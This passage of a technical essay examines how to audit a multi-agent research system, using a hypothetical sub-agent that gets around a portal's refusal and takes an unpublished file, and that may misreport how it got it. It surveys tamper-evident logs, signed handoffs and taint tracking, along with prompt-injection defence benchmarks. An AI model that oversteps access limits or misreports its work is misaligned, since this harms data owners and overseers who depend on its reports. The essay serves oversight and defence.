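The second line shows that C had already received the refusal when it opened the file. Both lines depend on the logging software keeping failed requests.

The software around the agent can record the method, the response and the credential without relying on C's account. It should store an identifier for the credential rather than the credential itself, so that nobody who reads the log can use it. Terms are harder to record because websites change them. The institute would need a dated copy, and a person or a model would still have to work out what the terms meant for C's request. Refusals in ordinary language also need interpretation, since a web server can report success while returning a page saying the file is for staff only.

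A self-report is least useful in the permission field, because an entry written by C shows only what C claimed to rely on. The software can instead attach the instruction C received and any grant from the owner, and leave the field empty if neither exists. An empty field does not prove that C did anything wrong, but it gives the orchestrator or a reviewer a reason to ask. Whoever keeps these records must also protect them against later alteration.

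### What citations and data standards leave out

An ordinary citation for c would list the statistics office as the author, with a title, date and address, just like a citation for a table the office had published. A careful reader might notice that the address did not open, but could not tell whether the office had removed the page or had never made it public.

Companies have developed fuller standards for describing datasets. In *Leading Corporations Introduce Data Provenance Standards*, the Data & Trust Alliance (2023), a consortium that develops data and AI practices for business, proposed eight:

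- source
- legal rights
- privacy and protection
- generation date
- data type
- generation method
- intended use and restrictions
- lineage

Each dataset would also have a unique identifier for its metadata. According to Help Net Security's *Cross-industry standards for data provenance in AI* (2024), the group later reduced the eight categories to three standards, which cover where a dataset came from, how it was created and whether others may legally use it.

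The CDP Institute says the source information must identify the legal entity responsible for creating the data, even when a different organisation issues the dataset. For C's file, the metadata would name the statistics office. If the file also had a label restricting it to internal use, an orchestrator that received the label could tell that c needed a closer look.

But the standards describe the dataset and do not record how someone obtained it on a particular occasion. "Generation method" would explain how the office collected figures from pharmacies, not how C reached the file. The Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* explains "legal rights" as authorisation to use the data and the circumstances in which it applies. That is closer to what the acquisition record needs, but the entry would be the same whether the office had emailed the file to the institute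 or C had taken it. Of the record's five fields, the dataset's metadata could supply part of the terms and perhaps evidence of a general permission. It would not contain the refusal, the credential or C's method of access.

The standards are still developing. OASIS (2025), a standards organisation, announced that it would take over the work, and its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) asked for comments on a first draft by 12 June 2026. The draft is meant to track the origin, movement, integrity and quality of data in a form that software can check automatically. OASIS's earlier *Call for Participation* also set the goal of tagging data down to individual columns. Finer tags would help identify which figures C took, but they would not show that the portal had refused C.

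Some specialised formats do cover permission. *The Data Tags Suite (DATS) model for discovering data access and use* (2020) describes a model for stating the conditions for access to a dataset. An agent could read these conditions before requesting access, but an investigator would still need evidence of whether the agent met them. ADAPT Centre's *The GDPR Provenance ontology* (2017) extends PROV to record consent under the European Union's data-protection law. It can represent both how a process should happen and how it did happen, and an investigator would want to compare the two for C. However, it is designed to document compliance with that law, and C's file need not contain any personal data.

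The institute could add the five fields to PROV today as its own attributes, which might be enough if it ran every agent itself. These attributes would be less helpful if C belonged to another company. The Cross-Domain Interoperability Framework describes PROV as a framework that users have to specialise for their own field, which can make the resulting records hard to use elsewhere. The other company's software might record a refusal under a different name or as a general error, and the institute's software could then read the graph without recognising that the portal had refused C access.

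## Keeping audit logs that can be trusted

An acquisition record can show the portal's refusal only if somebody logged the refusal correctly and nobody changed the entry later. The record's facts come from an *audit log*, a time-ordered record of what agents and systems did, which an organisation keeps for later inspection. Cryptography is good at exposing later changes to a log, but much less useful for showing that an entry was originally correct. An entry's correctness depends mostly on who wrote it.

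### Who writes the entry

C, the software that runs C, and the portal's web server could each record C's visit.

| Author | What it can observe | What it may leave out | What it may misstate |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Its instruction, its requests and the replies it reads | The refusal and the attempts that followed | How it obtained the figure |
| The software that runs C | Every tool call that goes through it | Web requests inside a script that C wrote | A refusal, if the server reports success and returns a "staff only" page |
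| The portal's server | Every request that reaches it, and its own reply | C's instruction, and the institute's name if C presented no credential | Who was visiting, if C's script identified itself as an ordinary browser |

A self-report is weak evidence of how an agent obtained something, because the agent could write the same sentence whether or not it was true. A can truthfully report that it downloaded its figure from the official statistics, but C could falsely write the same about the dose figure, and an investigator couldn't tell the two cases apart from that sentence. C could also mislead an investigator without meaning to, because it writes its message to pass on a finding and may leave out most of what it did, as the coding agents in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study did. An admission would be stronger evidence. If C wrote that it had got around a refusal, an investigator would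 have good reason to look further.

A signature doesn't solve this, since C can sign a false statement. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft submitted to the IETF, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) accept that an agent's records of itself can be useful for monitoring, but argue that these records alone don't give an outsider proof the agent's operator can't deny. They want tools and services to record requests "as observed at the boundary, not as reported by the Agent."

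The log kept by the software that runs C doesn't depend on what C reports, but the institute controls it and may want to change an embarrassing entry after a complaint. C could also change entries if it can run commands on the machine that stores them, so the software should send each entry to a separate machine immediately. The statistics office has the opposite interest and might exaggerate how clearly it refused. An investigator can therefore trust facts that appear in both logs the most. Differences between the logs are also informative. If the office's server received three requests and the institute's software recorded only one, C may have made the other two from inside a script. Since C presented no credential, the investigator would have to match the logs by time and network address.

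### Hash chains

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, often 32 bytes, in such a way that nobody can in practice find two texts with the same value. In a hash chain, the hash for each record r_i also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i)

For C's visit, the chain might begin like this, where h_0 is a publicly known starting value:

```
h_1 = H(h_0, "C requests the dose table")
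h_2 = H(h_1, "portal refuses")
h_3 = H(h_2, "C opens the unpublished file")
h_4 = H(h_3, "C returns the figure 14%")
```

Suppose somebody at the institute later changes the second record to "portal times out". That changes h_2, and therefore h_3 and h_4. Deleting or moving the record has the same effect. But nothing in the calculation is secret, so the same person could recalculate every hash and replace the old ones. The chain exposes this only if somebody outside the institute already holds the original h_4, which will not match the new one.

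An outsider who holds h_4 can check only the first four records. If the institute deletes a fifth record before sending out another hash, the outsider will see no mismatch, so the institute should send hashes out often. An attacker who takes over the logging machine can write whatever they like from then on, but cannot secretly change records that an outsider's hash already covers.

The institute could also keep two chains and show one to its auditor and the other to the statistics office. Outside witnesses can make this harder. In *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015), each witness can check that a new record has a higher sequence number than the previous record and contains that record's correct hash. The witness signs the new record only if both are right.

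### Merkle trees

Checking one record in a long chain is slow because the checker may need everything that came after it. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) report that checking one randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million could require up to 800 MB of data. Their design, which builds on a Merkle tree, needed 3 KB.

A Merkle tree hashes the records, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. For C's four records:

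```
L1 = H(r_1)    L2 = H(r_2)    L3 = H(r_3)    L4 = H(r_4)
N1 = H(L1, L2)                N2 = H(L3, L4)
root = H(N1, N2)
```

To prove that the log contains the refusal, r_2, the institute gives the auditor r_2, L1 and N2. The auditor calculates L2 from r_2, N1 from L1 and L2, and the root from N1 and N2, and compares this root with the one the institute published earlier. This is called an inclusion proof. The institute supplies one hash for each level of the tree below the root, and each level has half as many values as the one below it. Since 2^20 = 1,048,576, a proof for a log of about a million records needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the log adds one hash. The auditor doesn't have to read anyone else's records.

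Crosby and Wallach add a proof that a new root extends an old one. An auditor who kept yesterday's root can ask for this proof today, and an institute that has rewritten yesterday's records cannot supply it. This works only if the auditor asks for the proof, and Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering goes undetected when nobody examines the log.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees in this way. Under IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), if a log has signed a timestamp for a certificate but cannot prove that it contains the certificate, that is evidence that the log has malfunctioned.

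The table shows what each structure would expose in the case of the refusal.

| What happens to the entry | Hash chain | Merkle tree |
|---|---|---|
| The institute changes or deletes it later | The new chain does not match the hash that an outsider holds | The institute cannot prove that its new root extends the one an outsider holds |
| The institute shows its auditor and the office different logs | They find out if they compare hashes | They find out if they compare roots |
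| C's software never records the refusal | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| C's software records it as a timeout | No sign of it | No sign of it |

Both calculations use only what is in the records. If C's software never writes down the refusal, the remaining records still form a valid chain and a valid tree. If it writes "portal times out" on the day, the hashes protect that false entry just as they would a true one. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious user of their log can insert garbage. They guarantee only that nobody can secretly hide or change an entry once it is in.

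Agent developers don't seem to have adopted even this much protection widely. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident logs.

### Records that both sides sign

An event left out of a log is easier to discover if someone else has evidence of it. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) is a system built on this idea for networks of computers whose owners may not trust one another.

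When one computer sends a message, it adds a "send" entry to its own hash chain. It then signs that entry's number and hash and attaches them to the message. The recipient checks the signature, adds a "receive" entry to its own chain, and returns that entry's number and hash, also signed. Each side can now prove that the other logged the message. If the sender later produces a log that omits the message, the recipient can show the signed hash, which will not match that log. The recipient cannot invent a message, because a "receive" entry has to include the sender's signature.

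If the recipient doesn't reply, the sender passes the message to the recipient's witnesses, a small group of other computers. They treat the recipient as suspected until it answers, but this isn't proof of a fault, because the network might have lost the message. The witnesses also replay each computer's logged inputs through a reference copy of its software and look for differences in the output. Replay requires software that always gives the same output for the same input, so it works poorly for agents. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposed audit system for groups of agents and robots, can replay a run exactly only with fixed model weights and tightly controlled conditions. When the model runs on somebody else's servers, the system can provide only statistical evidence.

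PeerReview has limits that also apply to C. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Other computers cannot detect the false report from the station's messages alone. The portal's replies to C are likewise outside information unless the portal takes part in the protocol. Two dishonest computers can also conceal messages that only they have seen.

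*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies two-sided signing to bills. Its design, TOKENPROV, is for services in which an agent's software requests model calls, a broker chooses a provider for each one, and the user pays the total. At each handoff, the sender signs a description of the call, the recipient countersigns it, and both keep a copy. If the broker leaves a call out of its records, anyone who kept the countersigned handoff can send it directly to the auditor.

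Du, Feng and colleagues tested this against an attacker who could re-sign records for the parties it controlled and adjust its next attempt after each rejection, but could not change handoff records kept by other parties. An auditor that checked only individual signatures accepted the first false bill in all 100 rounds, whereas TOKENPROV rejected all 1,600 attempts. A simpler system that checked handoffs and matched them to receipts also rejected them all, which suggests that the matching mattered more here than TOKENPROV's proofs about the provider's computation.

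The auditor did not detect every form of collusion. When the broker and provider cooperated, it rejected all 500 attempts because the agent software's copy of an earlier handoff contradicted their account. But when the agent software and broker jointly hid a call, or when all three parties agreed on a consistent false history, the auditor accepted all 500 attempts in each case.

In the medicine report, the orchestrator and C could sign each handoff. This would record exactly which message the orchestrator received and help show what it could have known. But the institute runs both agents and probably controls both keys, so it is in the same position as the colluding parties in the test. Signing the handoff between C and the portal would be more valuable, because the institute and the statistics office have different interests. If the portal signed its refusal and C's software countersigned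 it, the institute could not later deny receiving the refusal, and the office could not fabricate one.

Public websites don't normally work this way. An encrypted connection assures C that it is talking to the real portal, but doesn't let C prove to anyone else what the portal replied. The owner of B's commercial database could require countersigned receipts for access, but a portal open to everyone can hardly do that, and an agent that skipped the protocol would look like any other visitor.

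In Du and Chen's scheme for handoffs inside a system, every signed message lists the hashes of the earlier messages that prompted it. If somebody deletes C's message but the orchestrator's next message refers to it, the auditor sees a gap and treats it as uncertainty, not as evidence that C did nothing. This works only for influence that passes through the recorded channel. If C left the figure in a shared folder and the orchestrator read it there, the auditor might see no gap.

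### The IETF draft on auditing agents

Kühlewind and Birkholz want to combine many of these methods in one architecture. In their example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket they cannot cancel. Without linked records, the user cannot tell which agent to blame or whom to ask for a refund.

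The architecture has three layers:

1. **Records from every participant.** Users, agents and outside services each record their own part in the interaction.
2. **Shared context.** Each request carries identifiers for the overall task, the preceding event, the acting agent and the party it acts for, for example in web headers or an access token. An auditor uses these identifiers to link the records.
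3. **Optional attestation and outside logging.** Attestation ties a record to evidence of which software was running and how somebody had configured it. A separate append-only log issues a receipt, so that nobody can later deny that the record existed.

The draft proposes four types of record, which would look roughly like this for C.

| Type | Content in C's case |
|---|---|
| Interaction | The institute's instruction to use published sources |
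| Delegation | The orchestrator's assignment to C, with its scope and expiry time |
| Action | C's requests to the portal |
| Authorization transition | The initial grant to C, and no later entry that widens it |

This would give an investigator much of the information missing from the institute's instruction and C's credential. However, the draft's sample action record has fields for the target and the operation but not for the outcome. The field names are only placeholders, and Kühlewind and Birkholz expect services to record outcomes themselves. If the portal doesn't take part, the refusal could therefore be missing from the records. And if C's script leaves out the shared identifiers, the office's log will contain requests that are hard to link to the institute.

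Kühlewind and Birkholz state that the design does not handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or collusion among operators in every role. They also allow each agent to store its own records and exchange them with other agents, which is simpler but requires more trust in whoever runs those agents.

The draft has no official standing. Version 01, dated 7 September 2026, is an individual submission by employees of Ericsson and the research institute Fraunhofer SIT, and it expires on 11 March 2027. Even if the IETF published it, it would be informational and not a standard. It lists most of the detailed formats as possible future work.

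### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. It applies from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, which covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It was therefore not yet in force in August 2026, when Du and Chen wrote that it was.

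*Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the storage rule for providers, the companies that supply such systems. Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. BAUER GROUP's draft compliance guide, *Record-Keeping*, gives the same six-month minimum for deployers under Article 26(6).

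The institute's research system would probably fall outside these rules, because a report on medicine spending is not among the high-risk uses. If the institute used the same agents to screen job applicants, the rules would apply. Even then, Article 12 does not require anyone to hash the logs, sign them or give copies to an outsider.

There is also some dispute about what a sufficient log contains. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and tool calls is not enough where people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This is one interpretation of the law, not a ruling, but C's case supports the practical point. A log of C's tool calls could be complete without showing whether the orchestrator had passed on the restriction to published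 sources.

### What to keep, and for how long

The protection requires little storage or processing time. In TOKENPROV's tests, the evidence for a request with eight model calls took up about 140 KiB, or roughly 50 GB a year at 1,000 such requests a day. The online work on records and signatures took 54 to 66 milliseconds per request, while a complete request on the smallest model took about 19 seconds. *Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) describes a scheme for smart devices that adds about 8 KB per device per hour, or 70 MB a year, but relies on a trusted third party. The contents of the log can take far more space, since a research agent may read hundreds of long web pages.

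Prompts and replies often include personal data or business secrets, which is a more serious problem than their size. In C's case, a full log would also contain the unpublished file, so the institute would keep a copy of information it should not have obtained, and anyone who broke into the log could take it.

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering only a hash of a conversation with the outside log and keeping the text elsewhere under stricter control. A hash alone does not always hide a short text, because somebody who wanted to know the dose figure could hash "doses rose by 1%", "doses rose by 2%" and so on until one matched. TOKENPROV prevents this by using cryptographic commitments, which mix in secret random data. The timing and number of entries still reveal something, as does an identifier that follows a task from one service to another. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose using a different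 identifier for each service unless someone needs to link them.

The main argument for full records is that nobody knows in advance which details will matter. To find out whether c prompted the orchestrator to search for a and b, an investigator would need the messages and their order, and a summary might well omit both. Full records can also clear an agent or organisation that did nothing wrong. Complaints can also arrive late, and Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping logs for months so that the relevant entries still exist when evidence of a fault surfaces. The statistics office might not notice C's visit until a yearly security review, after a six-month log had deleted the record of it.

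The case for limited retention is that most logs will never be needed, because few of the institute's tasks will lead to a complaint, yet any full log can leak and may contain details about patients, employees or unpublished research. Article 19 also refers to data-protection law, so an organisation cannot treat the six-month minimum as permission to keep everything indefinitely.

These arguments mostly concern different parts of the log, so the institute can set different retention periods for them. It could keep the five acquisition fields, the text of any refusal and the hashes for several years, and delete prompts and downloaded pages after six months unless somebody complains first. These deletions need not break the chain or tree if it covers only hashes of the contents. Crosby and Wallach also describe a way to delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that nobody removed anything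 else.

A hash can still be useful when the institute no longer holds the contents. If the statistics office kept the unpublished file, it could hash its copy and compare the result with the hash in the institute's log. A match would show that C had obtained exactly that file.

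## Tracing improperly obtained information into the final answer

Once an investigator has established that C opened the unpublished file, the institute has to work out which parts of its report depend on that file. Withdrawing the whole report would be safe but wasteful, since claim 3 rests on a published table and claim 1 has a second source of support. Security researchers and database researchers each developed a way to trace this kind of dependence before language models existed, and each method catches something the other misses.

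### Labels that combine

Security researchers use a *taint label*, a mark that passes from a piece of information to whatever a program computes from it. The theory dates to 1976, when Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* described how a computer system could keep secret data from reaching less secret files.

Denning assigns every piece of information to a security class and states which classes may flow into which others. A result computed from x and y belongs to class(x) ⊕ class(y), where the operator ⊕ gives the least restrictive class that both x and y may flow into. Under a few mild conditions, classes ordered by these flow rules form a mathematical structure called a lattice.

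A class can also be a set of properties. In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and medical information may flow only into files whose class includes "medical". The institute could do the same with the three kinds of wrong that make information improperly obtained, and label them "scope", "access" and "law". The published table a and the price index b would have empty labels, and c would have {scope, access}. Combining labels then means taking everything that is in either set:

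label(claim 2) = label(b) ⊕ label(c) = ∅ ∪ {scope, access} = {scope, access}

Each output takes the labels of its inputs, so the label remains through any number of summaries. The institute can also decide how the label affects the final document. Denning distinguishes files with a fixed class from files whose class changes with their contents. If the published report had a fixed, empty label, the software would block the addition of claim 2. A draft's label could instead change to match its contents, to warn the editor.

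### How claim 3 gets marked

The rule works well when a program's inputs are clear. A spreadsheet formula that calculates the rise in spending reads the spending table and nothing else. The orchestrator, however, has a, b and c in its context when it writes claim 3, and nobody can point to a part of the model's calculation that used only a. A cautious system therefore has to treat the whole context as input:

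label(claim 3) = label(a) ⊕ label(b) ⊕ label(c) = {scope, access}

Claim 3 is now labelled, although it would read the same if C had never visited the portal. This over-labelling spreads. Everything the orchestrator writes after reading c is labelled, including new assignments to sub-agents, and so are the results of those assignments. After a few rounds almost everything is labelled, and the label no longer helps the institute decide what to withdraw.

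### Keeping c out of the context

Over-labelling would be less of a problem if the model that directs the work never read c. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, achieves this with two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that a privileged model sees the user's request and writes a Python program for the whole task before any results arrive. A quarantined model reads the results but cannot use tools. A special interpreter runs the program, keeps track of which values each new value depends on, and checks security policies before each tool call. For the institute, part of the program might look like this:

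```
a = sub_agent_A("find the published spending table")
b = sub_agent_B("find the price index")
c = sub_agent_C("find the number of doses")
claim_2 = quarantined("compare prices with doses", b, c)
claim_3 = quarantined("state the change in spending", a)
```

The interpreter can give claim 3 only the label of a, because the call that wrote the claim received no other input. But the privileged model has to plan without seeing what the sub-agents find. This works poorly for research, because an orchestrator like Anthropic's reads the first findings and then decides what to look for next.

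*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a more flexible system from Microsoft in which the directing model still chooses each step after seeing the previous result. But if a result has a more restrictive label than the current context, Fides stores it and shows the model only a variable name. The directing model can pass that variable to a tool or have an isolated model answer a question about its contents. It can also limit the answer to yes or no, so that only one bit of information about the hidden data reaches it.

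Provenance labels can still be lost when agents pass information to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL is not enough to protect the whole system, because an agent that receives a plain text message treats all of it as a trusted instruction, even if the sender copied part of it from an untrusted page. They prove that, under mild assumptions, this can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents where at least one tool returns untrusted data. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps each value's provenance attached as it passes between agents.

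### What the benchmarks measured

Both systems were tested on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data an agent will read, such as an email telling it to forward private messages. AgentDojo, the usual benchmark, has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against Fides. With policies, none succeeded against Fides. None succeeded against the basic agent either once it had labels and policies, so Fides's main advantage is that it completes more tasks under them. Without attacks or policies, the basic agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four settings. With policies, the basic agent completed 42% and Fides completed 50%. With the reasoning model o1, Fides's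 lead doubled from 8 to 16 percentage points.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo at comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues later tested it on orchestrators with sub-agents and found a larger loss in performance. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised sub-agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models in each configuration. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average.

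The 12.9% comes almost entirely from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still have worked. On this evidence, institutes that use recent models may have less reason to adopt CaMeL as a defence against prompt injection, but they might still want its ability to track which data went into each claim.

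### A different problem

Improper acquisition is a different problem from prompt injection. C got around the refusal on its own; no attacker misled it, and its figure contains no hidden instruction. Fides's integrity labels separate trusted data from data that an attacker could have altered. An official statistic might well count as trusted, so C's figure could pass.

Confidentiality labels come closer. In one version, a document's label lists the people who may read it, and if something is derived from two documents, only people on both lists may read it. If the institute's software had a label showing that the statistics office restricted the file to its own staff, it could determine that nobody at the institute was allowed to read claim 2. But C took the file without collecting a label, so the software would have to create one from what it did observe, which is that C opened the file after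 a refusal.

Fides also checks its policies before tool calls and, by default, treats an answer to the user as harmless. That default makes sense if the danger is an agent sending private emails. For the institute, the harm would occur in the answer, so the institute would have to add a check there, which Costa and colleagues' design permits.

The yes-or-no answers show the difference even more clearly. A single bit can hardly carry a malicious instruction, so a Fides policy may let it through. But all that c contributes to claim 1 is one such bit, the answer to "did the number of doses rise?"

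The CaMeL experiments also leave open how well labels would work here. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off all policies on data and tested only whether attackers could change which tools the agents used. Nobody has yet shown how reliably either system would keep a figure like c out of a report.

### Provenance polynomials and the deletion test

A precise label can record that c went into claim 1, but not that a and b would have been enough without it. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) develops a notation for databases that keeps this information. Each row gets a variable, and each query result gets a polynomial built from those variables. Multiplication means the query used rows together, and addition means it had alternative ways to reach the same result. *Principles of scalable data management* (Gatterbauer) gives the example 2r² + rs. This result has three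 derivations, two that use row r twice and one that uses r and s once each.

The institute's claims are simpler:

- claim 1 = ab + c
- claim 2 = bc
- claim 3 = a

The institute sets c to zero to find out which claims still have support without C's file. Claim 1 becomes ab + 0 = ab, so the published figures still support it. Claim 2 becomes b × 0 = 0, so it has no derivation left. Claim 3 does not contain c, so it does not change. Green and colleagues call this use of provenance "deletion propagation".

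The institute can also use the same polynomials for other purposes by substituting different values. Setting every variable to 1 counts the derivations, and claim 1 has two. Gatterbauer also lists a version for access levels that replaces addition with the minimum and multiplication with the maximum. If "clean" ranks below "improper", claim 1 gets min(max(clean, clean), improper) = clean. The maximum gives each derivation the label of its worst input, because a derivation needs all its inputs, and the minimum then gives the claim the label of its best derivation, because one derivation is enough.

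| Claim | Polynomial | With c = 0 | Label from the polynomial | Label from the orchestrator's whole context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Consumption grew | ab + c | ab | Clean | Improper |
| 2. Prices rose faster than doses | bc | 0 | Improper | Improper |
| 3. Spending rose by 32% | a | a | Clean | Improper |

The result depends on the exact wording of each claim. According to the published figures, consumption grew by a tenth at constant prices. If the orchestrator had written that it grew by 14%, only c would have supported the claim, and setting c to zero would have removed it. Before relying on the test, an editor should therefore check that the remaining sources support the sentence as written, including any numbers or adjectives.

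### When the file only pointed the way

Suppose C returned its file before A started, and a footnote in the file named the published spending table. The orchestrator then told A to fetch that table. Claim 1 is still ab + c, and setting c to zero still leaves ab. But the institute might never have found the table (a) without the intrusion, so claim 1 depends on C's file in a way the polynomial does not show. Claim 3 has the same problem, although the file contributed nothing to its content.

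The institute could try to fix this by writing ac wherever a appears, to record that c led to a. Claim 1 would become abc + c and claim 3 would become ac, and all three claims would disappear when c is zero. That removes too much if A would have found the table anyway, which is quite likely for a table on a public portal. The choice between a and ac depends on what the orchestrator would have done without the file, which can't be determined from the algebra. Courts may ask the same question when they consider whether there was an *independent source*, a lawful route to the same information that did not depend on the improper one.

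Denning's work covers a similar case in ordinary programs. Suppose y starts out nonzero, and a program sets it to zero only if x is zero. Anyone who then reads y can tell whether x was zero, although the program never copied x. Denning calls this an implicit flow, and calls a direct transfer of data an explicit flow. Denning also describes a machine, designed by Fenton, that gives the running program its own label. While the program acts on a condition, its label includes the condition's label, and the machine blocks writes to any place that may not receive information with the combined label. For a file whose class changes with its contents, Denning's rule is to add the condition's class to the file's.

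Labelling the orchestrator's whole context has much the same effect. The orchestrator's instruction to A inherits c's label, and so does the table A returns. This crude method therefore catches the influence that the polynomial misses, but it would label the table even if the footnote had made no difference.

Neither Fides nor CaMeL rules out implicit flows completely. Fides guarantees only that data does not flow directly where it should not, so an observer may still learn something from the sequence of tool calls. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing this would forbid too much useful work. In CaMeL, a result can decide which branch of the prepared program runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a breach, because the privileged model wrote all the branches in advance. If the program had a branch that looked for the spending table when doses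 rose, c could trigger A's search without breaking CaMeL's rules.

### Why a language model's answer has no ready-made polynomial

A database can produce a polynomial automatically because a query specifies exactly how to combine rows. The database can track which rows it joined and which it treated as alternatives, and it can calculate the effect of deleting a row without running the query again.

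The orchestrator might only ask its model to "write a short report on these findings", with a, b and c attached. The model may have reached claim 1 by dividing 1.32 by 1.20, by reading c, or by both. It may also have drawn on its training, which could include the fact that medicine use has been growing in many countries. The finished sentence and its citations could be the same in each case.

The polynomial ab + c is therefore a judgement about which findings would justify claim 1, not a record of how the model arrived at it. An editor deciding whether the claim can stay needs that judgement, but can't tell from it whether the orchestrator would have made the claim without c.

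Software can record the exact derivation of some steps. For example, if the orchestrator runs a short script to divide the two figures, the record can show that the script read only a and b. Doing more of a report's arithmetic in code therefore leaves less of its provenance to reconstruct.

### Running the task again without c

The institute can test more directly whether c mattered by removing it and seeing what changes. The smallest version of this test keeps the stored findings from A and B and repeats only the writing. If claim 1 reappears, the orchestrator can reach it from the published figures. But if c prompted the search for a, this test misses that influence, because a is already among the stored findings. The institute would then have to restart from the point before C reported, let the orchestrator assign the work again, and make sure that neither its saved plan nor its notes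 mention the file. The new run takes about as many resources as the original, and the websites may have changed in the meantime.

One rerun also proves little, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. Even if claim 1 appears in all of ten independent reruns, the model could still omit it up to about a quarter of the time, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26). If it appeared in all of thirty reruns, that upper bound would fall to roughly a tenth.

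Removing one source at a time would also give misleading results for claim 1. The orchestrator can still rely on a and b if c is removed, and on c if a is removed, so each test would suggest that the missing source made no difference. Yet claim 1 needs at least one of these two routes. The institute would have to test removing combinations of sources, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional source. How much responsibility to assign to a source that was sufficient but not necessary is a further question about causation.

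Rerunning can also be a remedy. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies the messages that influenced a response and regenerates it from those alone. The new response is about as useful as the old one and can have a less restrictive label. For claim 3, the institute would ask a fresh model to write the sentence from a alone. The institute would not need to prove that c had no effect on the old sentence, because the model that wrote the new one never saw c. It would still need to know that c had not led the orchestrator to a.

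### Source attribution

Attribution methods compare each claim with the available sources and link it to those that support it. This takes less compute than a rerun and can give the institute a first draft of its polynomials. For claim 1, a good method would return a, b and c. A person or another program would then have to work out that a and b support the claim only in combination, while c is enough alone.

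Wang and colleagues observe that attribution research usually takes each source as given, so the institute would still need C's acquisition record to see that anything was wrong with the unpublished file. They also suggest a separate "candidate" link for content that appears to have passed from a source into a claim when nobody has established that the source supports the claim.

### Following meaning instead of exact words

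NeuroTaint attempts to trace both content and influence from an agent's logs after it has finished. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, designed it to connect untrusted inputs to later sensitive actions, such as sending an email or writing a report. It builds a graph of the run, which also covers information that an agent stores in memory and retrieves days later. When it reaches a sensitive action, it looks for content from the suspect input, starting with the cheapest test:

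1. a unique marker, which NeuroTaint added to the input when it arrived
2. overlapping text
3. similar meaning, according to a model that turns texts into numerical vectors
4. similar meaning to a small section of the input, in case the relevant passage is buried in a long page

If all four tests find nothing, NeuroTaint checks for influence. It replaces the suspect input with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action. This takes less computation than rerunning the agent, but the answer is a prediction. The model also outputs a confidence score, which Cai and colleagues caution against reading as a calibrated probability.

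The researchers tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Information from the suspect input reached or influenced the action in half of the scenarios. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms, for an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.928. Fides scored 0.522 and classified 202 of the 400 scenarios correctly, about as many as random guessing would. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Fides, which was designed to block risky actions, not to explain afterwards where their content came from. NeuroTaint's audit added an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, and each question about influence used 457 tokens.

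NeuroTaint's mistakes matter more to the institute than its average performance. It missed 7 of 42 cases in which the agent had reworded the information several times, as a chain of summarising agents does. It also wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the output only shared a topic with the suspect input. The institute's whole report is about medicine, so NeuroTaint could easily make the same error with claim 3.

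False alarms would also make up a larger share of flags in practice than in a benchmark where half the cases are genuine. Suppose a report contains 200 claims and 10 of them derive from C's file. At its TaintBench error rates, NeuroTaint would find about 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 15 of the other 190, so most of its flags would be wrong. An editor could still use them as a list of passages to check by hand.

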